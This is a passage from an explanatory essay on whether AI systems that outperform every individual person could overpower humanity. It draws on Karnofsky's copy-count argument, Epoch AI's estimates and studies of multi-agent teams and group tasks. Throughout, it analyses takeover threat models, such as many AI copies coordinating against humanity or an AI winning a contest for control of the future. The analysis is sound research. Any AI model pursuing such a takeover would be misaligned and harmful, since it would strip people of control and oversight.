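3. So people will eventually build systems that can overpower humanity.

Jenner and Treutlein support the first step by pointing out that people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases. Competition makes some goals harder still. If two rival political parties both use AI to place their advertisements, each needs a better system to win. Jenner and Treutlein expect that people will eventually want things that are harder to achieve than overpowering humanity, and will build systems that can achieve them. They assume that such systems are technically possible and recognise that many sceptics would disagree.

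People might stop before that point if more capable systems started to cause harm. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people are unlikely to build a system they know will have terrible results, but they worry that warning signs may not come in time. Methods for keeping AI systems in line with human wishes might work well up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail. Or things might get worse so gradually that people don't notice.

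This version avoids most of Grace's criticism by giving up the original inference. It no longer refers to the most capable human, so it would be unaffected if AI systems outperformed every individual for decades without being able to overpower humanity. Jenner and Treutlein even say that, on their framing, it makes little sense to ask whether "a superhuman AI" could take over the world. The argument also doesn't depend on a single brilliant mind, since many ordinary AI systems working together might reach the required level. Yudkowsky would probably not object to this, since he tells Chollet that it makes little practical difference whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently.

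The argument now depends on how far and how fast AI improves. AI could keep improving without ever becoming able to overpower humanity, because its progress could slow down too soon. A quantity that rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, and so on, similarly keeps growing but never reaches 1.

That level can also rise. A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post argues that people will get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to keep others in check. The commenter compares the post's argument to predicting that one soldier will eventually conquer the world because new weapons keep making each soldier more powerful. No soldier has done so, partly because everyone else gets better weapons too. One of the post's two writers concedes in reply that it does not deal with this point well, but expects AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it. Their argument therefore requires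 AI to improve faster than human defences, not just to keep improving.

### How much room there is above human level

Growth might also stop because there is nothing left to improve. Grace uses the word *headroom* for how far performance at a task can rise above the best human level. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom, but thinks this is not obvious and that the amount varies greatly between tasks.

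At some tasks, people are already close to the best possible result. No machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Forks may already be 95% as good as they can be, so an AI that designed them twice as fast could not make them twice as good. Other tasks leave little room for improvement because they are too hard for anyone. In weather forecasting, tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. Grace therefore doubts that AI will predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

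On other tasks, there is probably room to do much better than people do. If a task depends mainly on thinking time, a mind that thinks twice as fast can do twice as much of it. People also do some things very inefficiently. They can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would do arithmetic much faster. Grace suspects more complex thinking has similar weaknesses. For example, she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about the economy.

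*The Problem*, a statement of the case for AI risk, puts more emphasis on these weaknesses. It gives mental arithmetic as an example of a core scientific ability at which humans are far from optimal, and notes that evolution did not design brains for such work. It predicts that smarter-than-human AI will do drastically better in speed and working memory, the amount of information a mind can hold in use at one time. Working memory is a better example than arithmetic for a comparison with humanity as a whole, because people already have calculators, but notes and computers don't let anyone think about a thousand connected ideas at once.

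The first chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, according to its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*. Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of objection in 2017. He accepts that physics limits every mind, but compares this to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for anyone to survive. A limit on intelligence would protect humanity only if it were close to the human level.

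Soares's reply to Grace includes an example of what may lie above that level: "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are the structures in cells that build proteins from genetic instructions. He appears to mean that very powerful technology is physically possible, and that people lack it mainly because they haven't worked out how to design it. Yudkowsky similarly suggests in MIRI's reply that an AI that could work out how to make a protein of any desired shape might build its own biological machinery, and would then no longer need most of what the human economy produces. Cells prove that such machinery can exist, but not that anyone could design it without years of laboratory work.

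Contests differ from other tasks because the value of a performance depends on the opponent. A slightly better election campaign can decide who wins, whereas a slightly better fork is worth only slightly more. As long as the other side keeps improving, there is always a reason to improve further. Grace adds that an AI may beat humans at zero-sum contests without gaining more from them than humans did. If both sides in a trial have brilliant AI lawyers, for example, the verdicts may be much the same as before. This is less comforting when the contest is for control of the future, since an AI that won it would not need anything more. Greater ability also helps only where better play is possible, and even a superintelligence could only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child.

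Jenner and Treutlein reply that forks and similar examples don't matter, because their argument does not require headroom at most tasks. It requires a lot of headroom only at some valuable tasks, which gives companies a reason to build very capable systems, and at taking over the world. By the latter they mean that AI will be better at taking over than humans are at defending themselves. They are right that a few tasks would be enough. But they call both claims very clear and do not argue for them further, because they expect most of their readers to agree. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats the second claim as less certain, and lists whether an AI with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

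Taking over the world would be a contest, so a small advantage could be decisive. It would also require predicting how billions of people and their machines would react, which may be more like forecasting the weather. Grace thinks AI might manage schemes only slightly more complicated than people can before the world's uncertainties overwhelmed its planning. In that case, an AI could be much better than any human at chess, mathematics and engineering, but only a little better at the long-term planning that a takeover might require.

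## The view that many copies could match humanity

Grace expects only an entity on the scale of a society to achieve what a society achieves. AI systems might reach that scale through numbers alone. On this third view, matching humanity would take only a system that can do roughly what a competent person can do, and enough computers to run very many copies of it. The AI would not have to think better than the best human, so people who hold this view do not need to show how far AI could surpass human ability.

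### Karnofsky's estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks humanity would be in trouble even if no AI ever became much more capable than a person, so his argument doesn't depend on the more familiar story in which a vastly more intelligent AI invents weapons or manipulates people. He compares the AIs to highly skilled humans on another planet, with a population about as large as ours and growing quickly, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would worry about them even if none of them were geniuses.

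Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems work together to defeat humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He does not argue in this post that they would want to.

His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs each customer very little to run. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the same computing power could provide:

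10^30 operations / 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the AI system could use the computing power that trained it to run about 300 million copies for a year. According to Karnofsky, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

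Karnofsky calls this only a starting point. The copies could earn money to buy more computers, and they could look for ways to run on less computing power. Either would allow more copies, which could earn more and do more research. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions. If each copy had the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, their "virtual economy" might be at least as large as the human one.

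Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Karnofsky adjusted her numbers to describe a scenario where such AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. If each copy needed ten times as much and training took the same amount, there would be only 30 million copies, or 0.6% of the working-age population. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, because training would then take much more computing power, but the system would also arrive later.

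The estimate is cautious in one respect, because a copy can run day and night, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Running continuously, 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

The estimate also assumes that the first human-level system can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Nobody has built such a system, so today's copies are less complete workers than the estimate assumes. Karnofsky assumes that copies run by different companies and governments would side with one another against people, which is far from certain. He also treats 300 million copies as about 300 million times as useful as one. Whether this is true depends on how well copies work together, which researchers can already begin to test.

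### How many copies today's computers could run

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in October 2025, starts from computers that already exist. It divides the amount of text OpenAI's models can produce in a day by the amount that corresponds to one person's working day. Both amounts are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From estimates of OpenAI's hardware and of how much people use its products, Epoch AI calculates that the models can produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

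It is harder to estimate how many tokens match a person's work, and Epoch AI does this in two ways. The first assumes that people think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this number gives 80 million workers. But a model may need more words than a person to do the same task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. On this basis, 19 trillion tokens would match the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people.

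Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimates about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The central estimate is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about 0.1% of the working-age population in Karnofsky's argument. It applies only to tasks that the models can do.

A method closer to Karnofsky's gives a much lower number. If each worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI could run only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14, it could run about a million. The number of workers therefore depends as much on what counts as one worker as on the number of chips.

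OpenAI has since acquired more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) uses the power capacity of the company's data centres to estimate that it has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 1.1 million in the earlier estimate. If nothing else had changed, the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to about 11 million.

Two rougher estimates, both by individual bloggers, cover the whole world. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed calculates that all the AI chips in use at the end of 2024 could have done 8 million hours of expert work every hour, on tasks that models could already do. Because chips can run all week, that equals the work of about 34 million people on a 40-hour week, compared with roughly a billion knowledge workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for early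 2026, partly by dividing AI companies' revenue by what a digital employee would cost. The second figure is worldwide but lower than Epoch AI's figure for a single company, which shows how uncertain all these estimates are.

Forecasts for the near future are much higher. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after the first AGI. *Counting AGIs* quotes his forecast and similar guesses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. These copies would do as much thinking per hour as 50 million people, even if each thought were no better than a person's.

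### How fast the number could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that growth matters more than the current number. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, would be needed to contribute as much. Each year, running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper in computing power, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends allow

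10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies each year

Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. If Epoch AI's estimated 7 million digital workers multiplied 25-fold each year, they would outnumber the world's working-age population after about two years. It would take about seven years if only the hardware grew and running costs stayed the same. But these workers would still be copies of GPT-5, which cannot do every job. A more capable model may cost more to run, and companies tend to spend some of their gains on better models instead of more copies.

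MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on what happens after parity, the point at which AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers. They expect parity within two decades and think it could come in a matter of years. In their illustration, 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, growing 25-fold each year, would overtake the world's ten million human researchers in about a year and a half, and all eight billion living people in about three and a half years. In their conservative scenario, where training runs can't get larger and AI doesn't speed up its own development, research effort still grows fivefold each year.

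Progress would not grow as fast as the number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two reasons. People tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, while technology advanced at roughly the same pace. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, an effect known as "stepping on toes". To model this effect, they raise the increase in researchers to the power of 0.75. For a hundredfold increase, this gives

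100^0.75 ≈ 32

so a hundred times as many researchers would speed up research only about 30 times. Even with both effects, they calculate that ten years of fivefold growth would produce over 300 years' worth of technological progress at the current rate.

The exponent of 0.75 is based on human researchers and might be different for copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could be closer to 1, since adding human researchers may help less partly because the new recruits are less able, whereas copies are all equally able. But identical copies might be more likely to have the same ideas, which would lower the exponent. If it were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would speed up research only tenfold.

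More researchers would not shorten the wait for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some fields hardly depend on such experiments, and that in the fields that do, a huge supply of thinking would let people design much better ones. In a footnote, they model what happens if researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. They concede that in this model the case for a century of progress in ten years "no longer seems clear", especially because discoveries also get harder.

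AI copies doing AI research would need the same chips as their experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company would have to give up experiments to run AI researchers, so it should run none unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. This goes too far if the copies can also save computing power, for instance by finding a mistake before a large experiment starts. But the objection does show that a company probably wouldn't use all its chips to run copies, as Karnofsky's estimate assumes it would.

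### What copies can do that employees cannot

Counting copies as workers may also underestimate them, because they have abilities that no human workforce has. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which increase with more computing power:

- AI can take in and produce information very quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, or consider more things at once, if it has more computing power.
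- It can have a far larger working memory than a person, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- It can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- Its operators can copy it perfectly, including everything it has learned.
- Copies can share what they learn directly.

Sharing what each member learns could make the largest difference to a group. When a surgeon learns from a mistake, her colleagues have to read or hear about it. AI copies could each learn from different operations and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy would benefit from all of them. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. Developers still usually freeze a model's weights after training, so most of today's copies don't learn from their work in this way.

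A large group of copies might also be easier to manage than a large group of people. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day and needs layers of managers to reach the rest. An AI chief executive could communicate directly with every worker and exchange far more information than people can in conversation.

Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran much faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even by their own high standard. However, they consider it an open question how much identical copies gain from working together. Human organisations get more done partly because many people work in parallel and partly because those people have different skills. AI groups today get most of their benefit from working in parallel, and their "specialists" are often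 the same model with different instructions.

### Whether teams of agents outperform single agents

Karnofsky's calculation assumes that work can be shared among copies with little loss. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when this assumption holds. They compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work, while decentralised teams discussed the problem without a leader. Hybrid teams had a lead agent and direct discussion.

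The table shows the average success rate of the single agents and of the best type of team, with the change relative to the single agent.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
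| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Averaged across all tasks and team types, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The worst result came from independent teams in Minecraft, which did 70% worse.

Records of the agents' actions show why the results differed. In the financial tasks, three agents could separately study a company's news, official filings and operations, and a leader combined their findings. A single agent had to study these one after another and did not get far with any of them. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the supplies. Only the third agent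 did useful work, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget that a single agent could use for thinking.

Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. A leader helped contain mistakes. On a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, independent teams scored 17.2 and centralised teams 4.4. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

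These results are only limited evidence against Karnofsky's argument, because the total budget was fixed and each additional agent left less computing power for the others. In Karnofsky's scenario, each copy has its own computing power. The study still shows that some work cannot be divided among agents, and a million copies would not craft the wall any better than one. But it does not rule out that a million copies with a million times the budget would achieve more than one copy on work that can be divided, such as the financial tasks. The study also used small teams, only 20 problems each for the software and typed-command tests, and no models newer than 2025.

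### Two million agents without an organisation

Kim and colleagues put the agents into teams and told them what to do. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when nobody organises them. They studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had over two million members. They added their own agents, which looked like ordinary users but posted tasks, and watched how the others responded.

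The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Two of the models that most often power Moltbook's agents answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions correctly on their own. Moltbook's discussions reached the correct answer to 0.14%, mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Even on the 35 questions that received comments, only 8.6% of the discussions reached the correct answer, while the two models alone answered 14.3% and 20.0% correctly.

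A second test required very little reasoning. The researchers posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and spread the necessary facts across comments from different agents. Ninety-three posts got no reply. The other ten drew 12 attempted solutions, 11 of them correct. The agents could combine information from several sources, but they rarely tried.

The third test was simply to continue counting from the previous number. Of 50 posts, 35 received no response, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the sequence correctly. Most of the other comments were off-topic or spam.

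Psychologists use the term *process loss* for the part of a group's potential that it loses through poor coordination or motivation. The agents on Moltbook lost almost all of their potential this way because they mostly ignored one another. This is good evidence that many capable agents do not automatically become a capable group. It is much weaker evidence about what the same agents could do in a company that paid for their computing power and assigned them work. Li and colleagues did not run the same test on a human social network, where a stranger's chemistry problem might also go unanswered.

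### Whether agents build on one another's knowledge

Researchers have also begun to test whether AI agents can build up a common stock of knowledge over generations, as humans have.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages while working on tasks together. New agents learned some of these languages, including agents that could not have invented them alone. Learning of this kind is part of what makes culture cumulative. The other part is a long series of improvements over many generations, and *GlossoGen* claims only that today's models have the necessary ingredients for it.

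*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents can leave behind artefacts for others to find and use. In some runs, agents extended earlier artefacts, wrote down rules and set up institutions. In others, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Culture accumulated when three conditions reinforced one another: pressure from the environment, limits on what each agent could think about or remember, and artefacts that everyone could use. The limits may have helped because an agent that can remember everything has less need of what others have left behind.

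A third experiment measured how much knowledge is lost when one agent hands over to another. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a single agent that kept its experience over several "lives" with a chain of agents, each of which could pass on only a short account of what it had learned. With all six models tested, some knowledge was lost at each handover. Later agents did benefit from earlier ones, but the chain needed about twice as much experience, taking eight agents to get about as far as the single agent did in four lives.

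When people write a handbook for their successor, they pass on only some of what they know. AI copies could avoid this loss, because their operators could give a new copy the complete memory of an old one. But that would not combine the experience of a thousand agents who had each learned something different. Agents can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so they would still have to summarise for one another, unless developers found a reliable way to merge what they had learned.

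### Why copies repeat one another's errors

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same gaps in knowledge and the same misconceptions. If two copies get the same question and the same information, their answers differ mainly because language models choose words partly at random. A second copy is therefore less likely than a human colleague to fill a gap in the first copy's knowledge or correct its misconceptions.

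*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how similar the errors are on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. On the main set of problems, the correlation between the errors in two answers was about 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Averaging many answers cancels the random part of the error but leaves the shared part, which is most of the error for copies of one model.

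Using several different models has limited benefit because they often make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), researchers asked three models from different companies to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

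A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

Shared errors matter little in work where someone can check the answers. If a thousand copies each try to prove a theorem and one succeeds, a proof-checking program can identify the correct proof, even if the other 999 failed in similar ways. The same is true of software with good tests. Shared errors also matter less when the copies do different jobs, as most people in a large organisation do, although a blind spot they all share would affect every department at once. Shared errors are most harmful in forecasting, law and strategy, where people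 often have to act before they can find out who was right. On these questions, a million copies of a model may give hardly better advice than a few.

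## When beating every member means beating the group

Extra workers, whether people or copies of an AI, help with some kinds of work and hardly at all with others. So whether an AI that outperforms every member of a group also outperforms the group depends on how the task combines the members' work.

Li and colleagues, who tested the agents on Moltbook, use a definition that makes this precise. A group shows collective intelligence on a task when

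group's result > result of its best member working alone

An AI that beats every member of a group also beats the group if the group does no better than its best member. If the group does better than that, the AI can still lose to it. For example, if the best member scores 70 and the group scores 90, an AI that scores 80 beats every member but loses to the group.

In experiments described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*, teams performed anywhere from three times worse than their strongest individual to 60% better, depending on the task.

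### How tasks combine people's efforts

The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966) that a group's achievements depend on its task, its members' resources and motivation, and how they coordinate. In 1972 he classified tasks by how individual efforts combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe the three types that researchers have studied most:

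| Type | What sets the group's potential | Example | Effect of adding people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Pulling a weight | Potential rises in proportion |
| Disjunctive | The best single proposal | Solving a problem | Potential rises, but less with each person |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Climbing a mountain on one rope | Potential falls |

On a conjunctive task, where a mistake at any step ruins the result, an AI can beat the group without beating its best member. Suppose a job has ten steps, each done by a different person. If each person gets their step right 95% of the time, the group succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time.

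Real groups often fall short of their potential because of process loss. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study of US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, that had to solve a problem together. Crews failed to choose the right answer in one case out of ten when the pilot had already found it, and in one case out of three when the gunner had, apparently because gunners had the lowest status. People who brainstorm together also usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, mainly because only one person can speak at a time.

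Process loss makes a group easier to beat. An AI no better than the gunner would have outperformed the crews that ignored him. Teams of AI agents have a similar problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), agents worked together on tasks such as ranking items by their usefulness to people lost at sea. The teams did at least as well as their average member but not as well as their best one.

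But talking can also help. *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which two people who made visual judgements together did better than either could alone.

### Problems that only the best can solve

Grace's level 10 mathematics problem, which no human can solve, is a disjunctive task. If nobody can divide the problem into easier parts, the group can do no better than its best member, so an AI that outperforms that member also outperforms the group.

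How much an AI proves by beating every member of a group depends on who has worked on the problem. Grace notes that an AI's chance of getting far ahead of humanity depends partly on how few people are working on the problem. If only ten people have studied a question, the best of them may be far from the best that humanity could produce. An AI that beats all ten has passed the existing group, but perhaps not the group that would exist if governments decided the question was urgent.

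### Many independent tries

Grace's example treats ability as all or nothing, but often each person has some chance of success. If each of N people succeeds with probability p, and their tries are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is because the group fails only if all N people fail. Level 10 problems are the special case where p is zero, so adding more people doesn't help.

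Suppose 200 people independently look for a flaw in a code, and each has a 2% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 98.2%. An AI with a 60% chance on a single try is 30 times as likely to succeed as any one person, but far less likely than the group. A group of 46 would be enough to beat it. But if the AI can make five independent tries, its chance rises to 99.0%, slightly higher than that of all 200 people together.

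Adding agents helps much less when their chances of success aren't independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open-weight models on school-level mathematics problems, among other tasks. On average, a single agent answered 34.3% of these problems correctly. If 30 agents each had an independent 34.3% chance on every problem, at least one would almost always succeed. But at least one of 30 copies was right on only 54.4% of the problems, because copies of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems.

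In the extreme case, an AI with a 60% success rate always solves the same six problems out of ten and never solves the other four. More tries would not help it, and the 200 people would stay ahead. But their tries would not be fully independent either, since people with the same training tend to try similar approaches, so the group's true success rate would be below 98.2%.

A group also has to recognise a correct answer when one of its members finds it. This is easy with a code, because anyone can check whether the flaw is real. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had the agents vote on the answer instead, going from two agents to 30 raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the models had to answer before reasoning, and the two that reasoned first gained more from voting. None had more than 20 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models.

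### Averaged judgements

Steiner called a task compensatory if the group averages its members' judgements, so that one person's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič recount an example from 1907, in which the scientist Francis Galton collected fairgoers' guesses of an ox's weight. The guesses varied widely, but the middle one was within 0.8% of the true weight.

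Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of s, which is roughly the size of a typical error, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. If the errors have no overall tendency to be too high or too low, the variance of the average's error, or its standard deviation squared, is

s² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

The second part shrinks as the crowd grows, because it comes from mistakes that people make separately. The first part comes from mistakes they share, which averaging cannot remove.

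If 100 people each have a typical error of 10 kilograms, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the variance of their average estimate is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 20.8. The average's typical error is the square root of that, or about 4.56 kilograms. An AI with a typical error of 6 kilograms is much more accurate than any one of these people but less accurate than their average. It would only match the average of five such people.

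However, at a correlation of 0.2, even an infinitely large crowd would have a typical error of 4.47, because the shared mistakes would remain. That is no more accurate than five people whose errors are independent. An AI with a typical error of 4 therefore beats a crowd of any size, including all of humanity.

Copies of the AI, each with an error of 6, could beat any one person but could not match the crowd of 100 by averaging their answers. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, close to the previous section's figure for copies of one model, the average of even an unlimited number of copies would have an error of about 5.7.

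The crowd loses its advantage if everyone is wrong in the same direction. If all 100 people also tend to guess 5 kilograms too high, the crowd's error rises to about 6.8, which is more than the AI's error of 6. A crowd's accuracy therefore depends on both the number and the variety of its members. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models from different developers on Fermi problems, the team's error was about 26% lower than its average member's, and also lower than its best member's. Averaging the answers of five copies of one model reduced the error by only about 6%.

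### Work that adds up

On additive tasks, an AI can outperform every individual and still add very little to the group's output. If 100,000 experts work on a project and an AI does as much work as three of them, one copy adds 0.003% to what the group produces. Matching the whole group would take about 33,000 copies. Whether AI can do so therefore depends on how many copies today's computers can run, which the previous section estimates.

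Process loss changes this number. Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling weights each pulled less as their group grew. Later experiments traced much of this drop to people pulling hardest at different moments. If the 100,000 experts lost a third of their potential to process loss and the copies lost nothing, about 22,000 copies would be enough.

The number also depends on why the AI is worth three experts. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raises the number of researchers to a power below 1, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do. It uses 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. The first company grows fivefold and the second 50-fold, but each makes only about three times as much progress.

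If the AI is worth three experts because it works three times as fast, a team of copies does in one year what a human team of the same size does in three. With a power of 0.7, about 21,000 copies would match the 100,000 experts, and with a power of 0.3, only about 2,600 would. Speed helps more than extra members in this model because a faster team does not have more people to coordinate.

### Work that has to happen in order

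Speed matters even more when some steps cannot begin until others are finished. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limit. If a fraction f of the work has to happen in order and N workers can share the rest, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / N)

Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and five of those days go to steps that must be done one after another. If 100 people split the other 95 days of work, that part takes just under one day, and the whole project takes about six. A million people would still need five days, so adding people can never make the project more than 20 times as fast.

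A single mind that works 30 times as fast as a person finishes the project in 3.3 days, faster than a group of any size. An AI that is only ten times as fast as a person takes ten days, and 20 people can beat it even though it is much faster than each of them. Three copies of this AI can share the divisible work and finish in about 3.7 days, which is again faster than any number of people.

These figures assume that the steps consist of thinking. If the five days are spent waiting for cells to grow, the mind that is 30 times as fast has to wait too. It needs just over three days for the other work and takes about eight days in total, so the 100 people finish first.

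Greenblatt and Lifland apply similar reasoning to AI research. They imagine a company with 4,000 human researchers and an automated one with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. Both companies have the same computing power for experiments. Greenblatt's best guess, based on intuition rather than measurement, is that the automated company would make progress about 20 times as fast. Even on this optimistic view, progress speeds up by less than the researchers' thinking does.

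Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AIs don't think too much alike. If the AIs did, they could match or beat every individual researcher and still be worse than a group of humans.

### Work that no member could do alone

Division of labour lets a group do things that none of its members could do alone. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each part needs a different speciality, and the machine is only as good as its worst part. Each of ten specialists scores 100 on their own part and 10 on the others. Any of them working alone would build a machine that scores 10, but together they can build one that scores 100.

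An AI that scores 60 on every part would build a far better machine than any specialist could alone, but a much worse one than the group would. To beat the group on quality, it would have to score above 100 on every part, which means beating each specialist in that person's own field. "Better than every member" can therefore mean either that the AI does the whole job better than any one person could, or that it does each part better than the person who specialises in it.

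An AI that beats every specialist might still produce less than a group of them in the same time. A single copy might design each part better than anyone else but take far longer than ten people to design them all.

Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues explain in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) that, even without specialists, a group can sense more, remember more, process more information and act in more ways than an individual. For example, if each of three people can do one of four things, the group can choose among 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. A group can also keep knowledge after the member who discovered it has died.

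Pilgrim and colleagues, who mainly study animals, give an example of a group solving a problem that none of its members can perceive. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dark water. In a simulation, each fish could sense only the brightness at its own position, not the direction in which the water got darker. Fish swim faster in bright water and stay close to their neighbours, so the brighter side of the shoal moves ahead and the whole shoal turns towards the dark. A cleverer fish would not have this advantage by itself, because the necessary information is spread over many places, but an AI connected to many sensors would.

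To use these resources, members have to spend time communicating. They can exchange only so much information and may want different things. Some tasks also cannot be shared. Chimpanzees can hunt together, but a chimpanzee cracking a nut with a stone has to do it alone.

A group's advantage over its members can depend on how hard a task is as well as on its type. An ant colony chooses better than a single ant when two possible nest sites are hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference is obvious, because the colony sometimes amplifies a few mistaken first impressions.

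### Research, war and politics

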